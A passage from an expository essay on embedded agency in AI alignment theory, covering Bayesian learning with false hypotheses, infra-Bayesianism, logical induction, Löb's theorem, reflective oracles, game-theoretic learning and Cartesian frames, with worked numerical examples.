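The exponent, the number of heads minus the number of tails, is a random walk that moves up or down by one with equal probability on each flip. After 10,000 flips its standard deviation is 100, and in a typical run the numbers of heads and tails differ by about 67, which gives odds of more than $10^{20}$ to 1. By then, there is about a 94% probability that the agent is over 99% certain of one of its two false hypotheses.

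This certainty doesn't last. After another 10,000 flips, the agent has a one in four chance of favouring the other hypothesis, usually with similar confidence. A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent never settles on either hypothesis.

The guarantee still holds, because the agent's loss is within 1 bit of the better hypothesis's loss. But that hypothesis loses about 10,800 bits over 10,000 flips, while an agent that always predicted 1/2 would lose only 10,000. The agent predicted 1/2 before it saw any flips, so learning made its predictions worse.

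The agent also makes worse decisions. Once it is confident, it will pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if its favoured side comes up. If someone offers it this ticket for 60 cents before every flip, it will keep buying and lose an average of 10 cents per flip.

Endless reversals require an exact tie between the best hypotheses. If the coin instead landed heads 60% of the time, the exponent would grow by about 0.2 per flip and the agent would settle on 2/3. In simple cases like this, a Bayesian agent settles on the hypothesis with the lowest average log loss, but another hypothesis may lead to better decisions. Suppose the hypotheses are 1/2 and 2/3 and the true chance of heads is 0.6. The agent settles on 2/3, whose average log loss is 0.014 bits per flip above that of the truth, compared with 0.029 for 1/2. It will then pay 64 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 on heads and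 lose 4 cents on average, whereas an agent that believed 1/2 would refuse.

A larger set of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives the example of an agent that considers every possible bias of the coin equally likely, but assumes that the flips are independent. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, this agent's probability of heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which is Laplace's rule of succession. If the coin produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the agent's probability of heads after the first seven flips is exactly 2/3, but the next eight flips are all tails. The agent favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run. Predicting that each flip will repeat the last one would produce only 19 errors in the first million flips, but that rule is not among the agent's hypotheses.

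### Whether the truth could be among the hypotheses

The same essay argues that embedded agents cannot avoid this situation, because an agent cannot specify a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has. A commenter objected that learning doesn't always require running the hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which all points are connected to each other or the size of the largest group in which none are. Both numbers are hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner submits a network in which every point is connected to every other, the first function returns the total number of points and the second returns 1, so the learner can tell which function it is.

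One reply was that the example is valid but such cases are contrived. To have a true hypothesis about the real universe, an agent would need a set of hypotheses that someone can specify in practice, that the agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. According to the reply, this combination is extremely implausible. The objection does show that the difficulty of running a hypothesis is different from the difficulty of learning it, but it gives a bounded agent no reason to expect that any of its hypotheses is true.

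### Hypotheses that leave things open

An agent might do better if its hypotheses did not have to describe everything. Suppose it observes a string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and every odd-numbered bit is 0. It starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, even bits are always 1 and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.9. Under the second, every bit is a fair coin flip. Each pair of bits has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.25 under the second, so after ten pairs the odds are nearly 10,000 to 1 in favor of the second. The agent has rejected a correct rule for the even bits because the same hypothesis predicted the odd bits badly.

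Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, lets an agent keep such a rule without the guess. Each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed set of probability distributions that is also convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its members. The hypothesis "every even bit is 1" is the set of all distributions that give probability 1 to this rule, whatever they imply about the odd bits. The odd bits can't count against this hypothesis, which would still be true even if they were uncomputable.

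Since a set of distributions does not give a single expected value, the agent uses the lowest. For a hypothesis $\Psi$ and a payoff $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]$$

and the agent chooses the action for which this value is highest. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, illustrates the rule with the economist Daniel Ellsberg's urns. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other contains 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a \$100 bet on red equally with a \$100 bet on black for the same urn, but they value both bets less for the unknown urn. No probability for red explains this, because under any single probability the two bets on an urn must be worth \$100 in total. An agent whose credal set allows anything from 40% to 60% red in the unknown urn values each bet on that urn at \$40 and each bet on the known urn at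 \$50.

A Bayesian could also try to fill the gap in the even-bit rule by treating the odd bits as fair coin flips. That works for predicting the even bits, but it fails if someone who knows more offers bets on the odd ones. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* has an example of this kind. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses one of two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance that the answer is yes. A player can answer or decline, and gains \$1.10 if right and loses \$1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on which answer is true, expects to gain 5 cents by answering. But Omega knows the true answers and how Bob would respond to each question. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so Omega can pick one that he gets wrong three quarters of the time. His average result is

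$$\tfrac14\times 1.10-\tfrac34\times 1 = -0.475$$

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, includes in her credal set every way Omega's choice might depend on the true answers. Any fixed plan for answering then has a negative worst case, so she declines. Bob could also decline if he had a hypothesis in which Omega exploits him, but infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents that lack the right hypothesis. Ingrid's refusal depends on Omega being able to predict her. If she could answer by flipping a coin whose result Omega could not foresee, she would gain 5 cents on average.

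### Updating without abandoning a plan

Worst-case reasoning creates a difficulty when the agent learns something. Suppose a bag contains 30 red marbles and 60 others, each blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a marble. If it is yellow, the agent wins \$1. If it is not, the agent is told so, guesses red or blue, and wins \$1 if the guess is right.

Before the draw, planning to guess red guarantees only a 1/3 chance of winning, because all 60 of the other marbles might be blue. Planning to guess blue gives a 2/3 chance whatever the proportions, because the agent then wins with all 60, so it plans to guess blue. If it then hears that the marble is not yellow and applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in its set, the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of blue could be zero, since there may be no blue marbles. The agent therefore switches to red and loses its 2/3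 guarantee.

Infra-Bayesianism prevents this with extra bookkeeping. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, each member of the set consists of a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a payoff $f$ at

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

When the agent observes an event, it removes the outcomes that the event rules out, but adds the value it would have received from them to the offset. It then rescales the whole set so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

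If there are $n$ blue marbles, the offset after hearing "not yellow" is $(60-n)/90$, the value of the yellow marbles. The remaining weights are $30/90$ for red and $n/90$ for blue. No rescaling is necessary here, and the two guesses are worth

$$\text{red: } \frac{30}{90}+\frac{60-n}{90} = \frac{90-n}{90}, \qquad \text{blue: } \frac{n}{90}+\frac{60-n}{90} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Red is worth 1/3 in the worst case and blue is worth 2/3, so the agent keeps to its plan. The offset reflects the fact that if there are few blue marbles, there were many yellow ones, so the agent had a good chance of winning before it had to guess. When every hypothesis is a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. The drawback is that the agent must keep track of what it would have gained in situations that did not occur.

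### How well such an agent can learn

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that faces a series of decisions. A hypothesis $M$ assigns a credal set $M(a)$ to each action $a$, and it is true if the environment always draws its response from that set. The environment may choose within the set differently each time, even maliciously. Let $V_M$ be the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew $M$. The agent's regret after $T$ rounds is

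$$T\,V_M - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{total reward}\right]$$

in the worst environment that $M$ allows.

Several hypotheses can be true at once, which partly answers the worry that such agents are too pessimistic. If every even bit is 1 and every odd bit is 0, then "every even bit is 1" is true, and so is the more specific hypothesis that every odd bit is also 0. An agent with low regret for all its hypotheses eventually gets at least roughly the reward that the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So it can learn to exploit a regularity in the odd bits if one of its hypotheses describes that regularity.

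Kosoy's 2024 thesis proved a regret bound for problems in which the credal sets depend linearly on the action. In one example, the agent times the traffic lights in a neighbourhood whose residents make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The agent knows neither the average nor the rule behind the division, and its hypotheses specify only the average. The bound on its total regret over $N$ days grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the number of days roughly halves the bound on its average daily regret. The algorithm adapts a classic method that is optimistic about whatever the agent has yet to learn. The agent is pessimistic about what its hypotheses leave open but optimistic about which hypothesis is true, and this optimism gives it a reason to explore.

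Appel and Kosoy improved this bound, which had grown with the square of the number of dimensions of the hypothesis space and now grows only in proportion to it. They also studied robust Markov decision processes, in which the environment chooses each transition from a set of distributions. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{H^2S^3A\,T}$$

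up to logarithmic factors. An earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$. With a million times as many episodes, the new bound on average regret falls by a factor of 1,000, while the earlier one falls by a factor of 100.

Their more general result describes which problems an agent can learn. At any stage, some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from the agent's current estimate. A good action should either do well under all of those hypotheses or produce evidence that separates them. The decision-estimation coefficient measures the regret that remains when the agent makes this trade-off as well as possible, among hypotheses within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of its estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and the agent has a good enough method of estimation, its total regret grows no faster than $T^p$ for some $p < 1$. If the coefficient shrinks more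 slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can achieve this. The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. When the coefficient shrinks as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, for example, the upper bound is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $T^{1/2}$.

Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) studies prediction with set-valued hypotheses. The learner may give several answers at once, and it makes a mistake if none of them is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. For every set of hypotheses, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds either stays bounded, grows as $\sqrt{N}$, or grows in proportion to $N$.

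All these results still require a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one credal set contains the truth. If one even bit in a thousand is 0, "every even bit is 1" is false, and the agent needs a looser hypothesis, such as that each even bit is 1 with probability at least 0.99, whatever came before. A bounded agent can still meet the weaker requirement much more easily than it could give a complete description of the world. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can use ordinary probabilities to describe how objects move but needs credal sets to describe the people around it.

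### The costs of pessimism and computation

The first small implementation shows what worst-case reasoning can gain and lose. Aryal and colleagues gave agents a choice of two arms. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the arm more likely to give the reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was more likely to give the reward, but not to whether the world was risky.

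When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in those worlds was 9.6, the regret from pulling the trapped arm once. A Bayesian agent that gave risky worlds a prior of 1% had a median regret of about 610, but one with the correct prior of 99% did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm almost every time. Its median regret was 39.6, about a hundred times the 0.4 of a Bayesian with the correct prior. The experiment therefore shows that caution is valuable when the prior is badly wrong, but increases regret when it is unnecessary.

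In another test, the agent knew only that one arm paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other between 0.4 and 0.8. It always chose the second arm, and would have done so no matter how often the first did better. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct, because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payoff. An agent with only this hypothesis has nothing to learn, so it would also need sharper hypotheses, such as that the first arm always pays off at least 60% of the time. Their implementation handles only small problems in which the state never changes, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

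Pessimism about the quality of the evidence also slows learning. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) models a learner who does not know how reliable the data are and guards against the worst case. This learner systematically infers too little from the data. Even when it learns the truth, it does so much more slowly than a learner who knows how reliable the data are and whose errors shrink exponentially.

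The computation required is a more basic problem for a bounded agent. Appel and Kosoy do not claim that their algorithms are efficient, and they leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves $\sqrt{T}$ regret in robust Markov decision processes. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) calls a learner statistically efficient if its regret grows more slowly than time under every hypothesis, and computationally efficient only if it also runs in polynomial time.

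Kosoy has separately looked for efficient predictors that could do part of what Solomonoff's does. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) replaces Kolmogorov complexity with simpler measures, such as the size of the smallest finite-state machine that computes each symbol from the digits of its position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, which begins 01101001, a symbol is 1 when the binary form of its position has an odd number of 1s, which a two-state machine can compute. The paper's algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the number of mistakes it makes on such a sequence grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. These guarantees cover sequences that are simple in this sense, a much smaller class than the computable sequences.

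### Knowing the laws but not their consequences

Worst-case hypotheses help an agent that doesn't know what the world is like. But an agent inside the Game of Life that knows the exact rules and starting pattern still can't compute most of what they imply.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why Bayes' rule fails when an agent doesn't know the consequences of its hypotheses. To rescale the odds after an observation, the agent needs to know what probability each hypothesis assigned to that observation. Treating mathematical facts as observations doesn't solve the problem. If the agent starts with a computable prior over mathematics and updates on each theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing wildly, much as they do in the coin example.

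A classical defence of probability theory is that an agent with incoherent beliefs will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. An agent that doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs can't avoid every such set, because someone who has proved more theorems can always find one. A weaker standard is to avoid losing to anyone who uses only quick calculations. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues turned this idea into a theory in *Logical Induction* (2016).

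### A market in sentences

The theory treats the agent's probabilities as market prices. Each day, the agent prices finitely many sentences of a formal language. A share in a sentence pays \$1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Meanwhile, a deductive process outputs more and more proven sentences.

A trader is a rule that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell at the current prices. Its holdings have a value under each assignment of truth and falsehood to the sentences that is consistent with what the deductive process has published. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such assignments, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them, where "efficiently computable" usually means that the trader's calculation on day $n$ takes time polynomial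 in $n$.

Suppose a sentence is priced at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and be sure of receiving \$1. If this gap appeared every day, the trader could gain 10 cents a day without risk. A logical inductor must therefore bring the sum of the two prices closer and closer to \$1, although it may not be exactly \$1 on any given day.

A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above, no price would stop it from trading. If it instead reduced its orders gradually to zero as the price approached 50 cents, it would not trade at 50 cents.

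Garrabrant and colleagues use this property to construct a logical inductor. They list all the efficient traders, limit how much each can lose, and combine them into one large trader that gives less weight to traders further down the list. Each day, the algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. No single trader can exploit these prices, because the combined trader would then also gain without limit. The construction resembles Solomonoff's prior, with betting strategies in place of programs that generate the data.

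### What follows for calibration

In a version of Savage's example of a remote digit of π, the market on day $n$ prices the sentence "digit number $2^n$ of π is a 7". Traders do not have time to compute the digit that day, but the deductive process eventually settles each sentence. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient method predicts them better than chance. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share each day and gain 20 cents on average, limiting its risk by trading small amounts until earlier sentences were settled. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents, so the agent can give a reasonable probability to a digit that it has not computed.

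The same reasoning gives a form of calibration. In any efficiently listed series of sentences that the deductive process will eventually settle, the share of true sentences among those the market prices at about 30 cents may drift away from 30% for a time. But it has to keep coming back to about 30%, because a trader could profit if it stayed permanently above or below that level.

The Bayesian with two false hypotheses about a fair coin has no such protection. A simple trader could sell the Bayesian's favoured side at 67 cents and would make about 17 cents per flip. If the market priced sentences about the coin, and the deductive process published the results, the price of heads would have to approach 50 cents. This would happen even without a hypothesis that the coin is fair, because the traders correct the price.

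### The limits of logical induction

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The criterion allows a market to misprice sentences for a billion days, as long as no efficient trader can keep profiting forever. So a bounded agent that has to act next week cannot use the criterion to judge how good its current probabilities are.

The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. It handles ever more traders and must find prices that hold up under every possible combination of truth values, which double in number with each additional sentence. The definition requires the traders to be efficient, but not the algorithm that sets the prices. The shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), calls logical induction a partial solution and notes that the polynomial time limit on traders is not essential to the definition. The definition could therefore require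 protection only against a weaker class of traders, which might take less computation.

Finally, logical induction gives probabilities but no rule for choosing actions, and its betting argument works only for sentences that are eventually settled. If an agent never takes an action, no observation will show what would have happened if it had, so a trader has no sure way to profit from a wrong price.

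### What each approach leaves unspecified

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave out parts of the world, such as the odd bits, without assigning them probabilities, and the agent still has a rule for choosing. But the agent has to find the worst case over each credal set, and the theory assumes it knows all the consequences of its hypotheses. A logical inductor can leave consequences uncomputed, but it has to assign a single probability to each sentence it considers. It cannot record that it has no basis for a probability, which Ellsberg's subjects seem to do with the unknown urn.

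An infra-Bayesian agent needs at least one true hypothesis, however vague, whereas a logical inductor doesn't because it is judged by how well efficient traders do against it. In return for assuming a true hypothesis, the infra-Bayesian results bound the regret after a stated number of rounds. Logical induction cannot give such a bound.

Appel and Kosoy have combined some of the methods. Their estimation algorithm is a prediction market, an idea they credit partly to work on logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions contradict it. The algorithm also includes a pessimistic bettor, which makes money if the market overestimates rewards, because a vague hypothesis's own bettor may be unable to correct overoptimism. For example, if a true hypothesis implies only that an action earns at least 0.7, the market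 can keep predicting 0.9 without contradicting it, even if the action always earns 0.8.

The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. A bettor that kept making money would eventually have more than this total, which is impossible, so the market's predictions cannot contradict a true hypothesis for long. With $|\mathcal{H}|$ hypotheses, the total error is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal{H}|/\delta)$ with probability $1-\delta$. For 1,000 hypotheses and 99% confidence, this is about 12, close to the corresponding result for Bayesian updating with a true hypothesis. The bound holds after any number of rounds, unlike the guarantees for logical induction. But the bettors represent hypotheses about observations, and the algorithm has to compute what each one implies, so it does not handle logical uncertainty.

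Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022), comes closer to a combined theory. Its hypotheses are sets of joint distributions over the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs, so an agent can be uncertain about a program's output in the same way as about a physical fact. This puts logical uncertainty inside the infra-Bayesian framework, but it does not provide an efficient way to compute with such hypotheses.

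## Models that must include the agent itself

A hypothesis about the whole world must also cover the agent, including what the agent is about to do. Two arguments, which are easy to confuse, suggest that no agent can have such a hypothesis in full. The size argument is that a complete model of the agent would not fit inside the agent. The diagonal argument is that a forecast can influence what it forecasts and so make itself false. It is named after a proof method in logic that constructs something different from every entry on a list.

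### What a program can know about itself

The size argument fails for programs, since some of them print their own source code. An English instruction can do the same:

> Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the next phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction. The same words serve once as a command and once as material to write down, so the instruction does not need a copy inside a copy. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises this trick. For any task that uses a program's source code, there is a program that obtains its own source code and carries out the task with it.

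The size argument does apply to an agent's changing memory. If all 100 bits of an agent's memory can vary independently, a self-model that occupies 40 of them can distinguish at most $2^{40}$ of the $2^{100}$ possible states. An agent can therefore know its own program completely while keeping only a partial record of its current state.

An agent that knows its own program still can't find out what it will do by simulating its complete run step by step. Suppose a program does this and then uses the result. If the run took 1,000 steps, the simulation alone would need at least 1,000, leaving none for using the result. The same is true of any finite number of steps, so the program never finishes. A program may still be able to predict its output without simulating the whole run. For example, if its last line prints 0 whatever happens earlier, it can work out its output by reading that line.

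### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The diagonal argument applies however much memory and time the forecaster has. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road. The builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else, so the map will be wrong however detailed it is. It could have been right if the builders had never seen it. An agent that uses a forecast of its own behaviour to decide what to do is like the mapmaker and the builders combined.

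Even a correct self-forecast can make it hard for an agent to evaluate its alternatives. Suppose an agent can take \$5 or \$10 and is certain that it will take the \$10. To evaluate the other option, it might calculate the probability of each result given that it takes the \$5. That calculation divides by the probability of taking the \$5, which is zero, so these probabilities are undefined.

An agent that reasons by proof can make a worse mistake. Suppose it looks for proofs of what it would receive for each choice. If it proves that the \$5 option pays more, it takes the \$5, and otherwise it takes the \$10. If it proved the statement "if I take the \$5 I get \$5, and if I take the \$10 I get \$0", it would take the \$5. The statement would then be true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10, and logic counts an "if" claim as true when its condition is false.

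The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the \$5. More computing power doesn't prevent this mistake, because a longer search causes it.

### Limits on inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, used diagonal reasoning to derive limits on all physical devices that observe, predict or remember. The basic argument has four premises:

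- There is a set of possible histories of the universe, and the device is part of each history $u$.
- In each history the device has a setup $X(u)$, which includes the question it has to answer.
- In each history it reaches a conclusion $Y(u)$, which is 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", and each answer occurs in some history.
- The device can infer a quantity $\Gamma$ only if, for every possible value $\gamma$, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?"

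The guarantee must cover every history with that setup:

$$Y(u) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \Gamma(u)=\gamma\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose $\Gamma$ is the device's own conclusion, and the question is "Is your answer no?" To be correct, the device would have to answer "yes" exactly when it answers "no", which is impossible. Every device therefore has at least one quantity that it cannot infer.

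Two devices also cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Someone could ask device A, "Is B's answer yes?" and device B, "Is A's answer no?" A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ. Wolpert also defines strong inference devices, the counterpart of computers that can run any program, and shows that no universe can contain more than one.

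These limits apply to both bounded and unbounded devices, since no premise mentions memory, speed or the laws of physics. They rule out a device that can infer everything, but not one that is right about everything except a few questions about itself. The argument also requires the device to answer, but *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) notes that a device may reach no conclusion for some setups, just as a program may produce no output for some inputs.

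Choosing an answer at random does not help with "Is your answer no?", because both answers are wrong. It can help when the question is about a probability.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. One such oracle determines whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. But it cannot in general determine whether programs that consult it will stop. That would require a more powerful oracle, which would have the same limitation for programs that consult it, and so on without end.

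Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a type of oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs may also flip coins. Let $P(M)$ be the probability that program $M$ outputs 1 rather than 0. For any program $M$ that is certain to finish and any fraction $p$, one can ask the oracle whether $P(M)$ is greater than $p$. It follows three rules:

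- If $P(M) > p$, it answers "yes".
- If $P(M) < p$, it answers "no".
- If $P(M) = p$, it may answer at random.

A program can use the oracle to do the opposite of its own forecast. It queries the oracle on whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the oracle answers "yes" and 1 if it answers "no". Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers "yes", so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes", making $1-q$ equal to 0, a contradiction. If $1-q$ were less than 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no", making $1-q$ equal to 1, also a contradiction. The only remaining possibility is $q = 1/2$, so the oracle answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the program outputs 1 half the time.

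If the program's threshold is 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that the oracle must answer "yes" 30% of the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rules for all such programs at once. A program can also estimate a probability by using the oracle to repeatedly halve the range it could lie in. Ten queries narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide.

An agent can use such an oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 earns \$20 and action 1 earns \$15, which the agent values at 1 and 0.75. It considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

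$$\frac{u(1)-u(0)+1}{2} = \frac{0.75-1+1}{2} = 0.375$$

where $u(a)$ is the value of action $a$. The agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. The answer is "no", so it takes action 0. The method also works when the values depend on other agents that are consulting the oracle at the same time.

Matching Pennies is one such case. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player tried to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program would finish. With a reflective oracle, both players choose heads with probability 1/2, because any other probability would give one of them a reason to switch.

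More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. They also prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, both can choose left or both can choose right. The oracle determines which of these happens, so drivers who consult the same oracle can coordinate without experience or communication.

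The agent's own program is short and queries the oracle only once, but the agent is still unbounded because the oracle solves the difficult part of the problem and no computer can replace it. The theory also assumes that the laws of physics can be computed with the same oracle. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, these agents, like AIXI, need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs.

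### The grain-of-truth problem

Reflective oracles also solved an old problem about learning. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn each other's strategies by Bayesian updating. Their results required each player's prior to contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. This form of realizability is harder to satisfy when the world contains other learners.

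Meulemans and colleagues explain why in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Alice works out her best strategy given her beliefs about Bob, but it may not be on Bob's list. Adding it to his list changes his beliefs and therefore his best strategy, which may no longer be on Alice's list. Adding that one changes Alice's best strategy, and so on. This stops only when each person's list already contains the other's best strategy, given the other's beliefs.

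Some small lists meet this condition. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. A player always scores more in a round by defecting, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose every strategy on the list cooperates until a chosen round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is also on the list. But a player with this list could never learn to predict an opponent who goes back to cooperating after a defection.

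A much larger list contains every strategy that a program can compute with a reflective oracle, including all ordinary computable strategies. It also contains the best responses to these strategies, because a program can use the oracle to compare expected rewards. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used this idea in 2016 to solve a version of the problem in which the players do not know the game.

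*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting. It proves that Bayesian players of a known repeated game eventually behave almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. If the players know neither the game nor that other players exist, but use posterior sampling, the probability that a player's strategy is within any chosen distance of the best response approaches 1.

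Earlier theorems had suggested that such results were impossible. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that after small random changes to the payoffs in Matching Pennies, the players almost never learn to predict each other. A rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly equal value, and random changes almost always make the values unequal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their framework does not allow changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the two values exactly equal because it has some freedom in how it treats programs that never finish. This removes the contradiction, but the result depends heavily on fine adjustments by an oracle that no real player has.

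Wyeth and colleagues also show that the strategies can be limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. For example, an algorithm can guess that a program will run forever and change its guess if the program stops. While the program is still running, nobody can be sure that the guess will not change. The result improves on AIXI, which is not limit-computable. But an agent with a deadline still cannot use it, because it puts no limit on how long a good approximation takes, so the agents are not bounded in time or memory.

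### The missing boundary between agent and world

A reflective-oracle agent is a program inside the world, but someone still has to specify which part of the world is the agent's action. In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this separation between agent and world in a theory called space-time embedded intelligence. The environment runs the agent's program and can change it like any other part of the world. Orseau and Ring compare programs up to a given length by how well the future turns out if each is placed in the world.

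The agent in this theory is bounded, because its initial program has a limited length and the environment does its computing. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that the theory defines intelligence through an extremely intelligent designer, who considers reality from outside and selects an agent to put into it. An embedded agent cannot consider reality from outside. Bounded optimality also leaves the search for the best program to someone other than the agent.

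Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which he introduced in 2020, treat the boundary as one of many ways to describe a world. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that gives the resulting world for each combination. Suppose a gardener decides when to open a greenhouse vent:

| Gardener's option | Hot day | Cool day |
|---|---|---|
| Always open | Hot, open | Cool, open |
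| Always shut | Hot, shut | Cool, shut |
| Open only if hot | Hot, open | Cool, shut |
| Open only if cool | Hot, shut | Cool, open |

The gardener controls the vent, because one option guarantees it is open and another guarantees it is shut. The gardener also observes the weather, because for any two options, a third follows the first on hot days and the second on cool days. Without the last two rows, the gardener would still control the vent but could no longer observe the weather. The frame therefore defines observation by what the agent can do and needs no separate input channel.

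No agent can both control and observe the same fact in this sense. If the gardener could also observe the vent's position, the gardener would have an option that shuts the vent if it is open and opens it if it is shut. This option would always require the vent to be in the opposite position from the one it is in, which is the same contradiction as in the earlier diagonal argument.

The same set of possible worlds can have many frames. The agent might be the gardener in one frame and the whole household in another, while a third might swap the roles of the gardener and the weather. The theory of Cartesian frames describes how these frames are related but does not specify which one to use. It also sets no limit on the agent's computation, because it does not describe how the agent selects an option.

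### Connecting experience to physics

Naturalized induction is the problem of learning a world model that contains the learner. An agent that regards itself as part of the physical world also has to connect that world to its experience, because the laws of physics are not stated in terms of anyone's observations. AIXI does not have to make this connection, since each of its hypotheses predicts observations directly.

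Demski and Garrabrant describe a 2013 proposal by Rob Bensinger, in which the agent separates its knowledge of itself from introspection, its hypotheses about the physical universe, and a bridging hypothesis that connects the two. Suppose a robot receives images through a cable from a camera on a roof. One bridging hypothesis is that its images show whatever is in front of the roof camera, and another is that they show whatever signal comes through the cable. Both fit all its past experience. If someone plugs the cable into a camera in the cellar, the first predicts more images of the roof and the second predicts images of the cellar.

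A bridging hypothesis could also be too flexible. If any map were allowed, it could match any experience to any physical process, as with the rock and the weather record. A penalty for complexity would help. Picking out one location among about a million takes 20 bits, while a bridge that simply lists 1,000 unpredictable yes-or-no readings takes about 1,000 bits. Under a prior like Solomonoff's, the list would start with a weight about $2^{980}$ times smaller than the location's.

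Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this three-part structure is right. Each hypothesis describes the universe as if from outside, and babies do not seem to learn this way. The proposal also organises knowledge without specifying a complete agent, so whether a bounded agent could use it remains open.

### Predicting oneself as part of the universe

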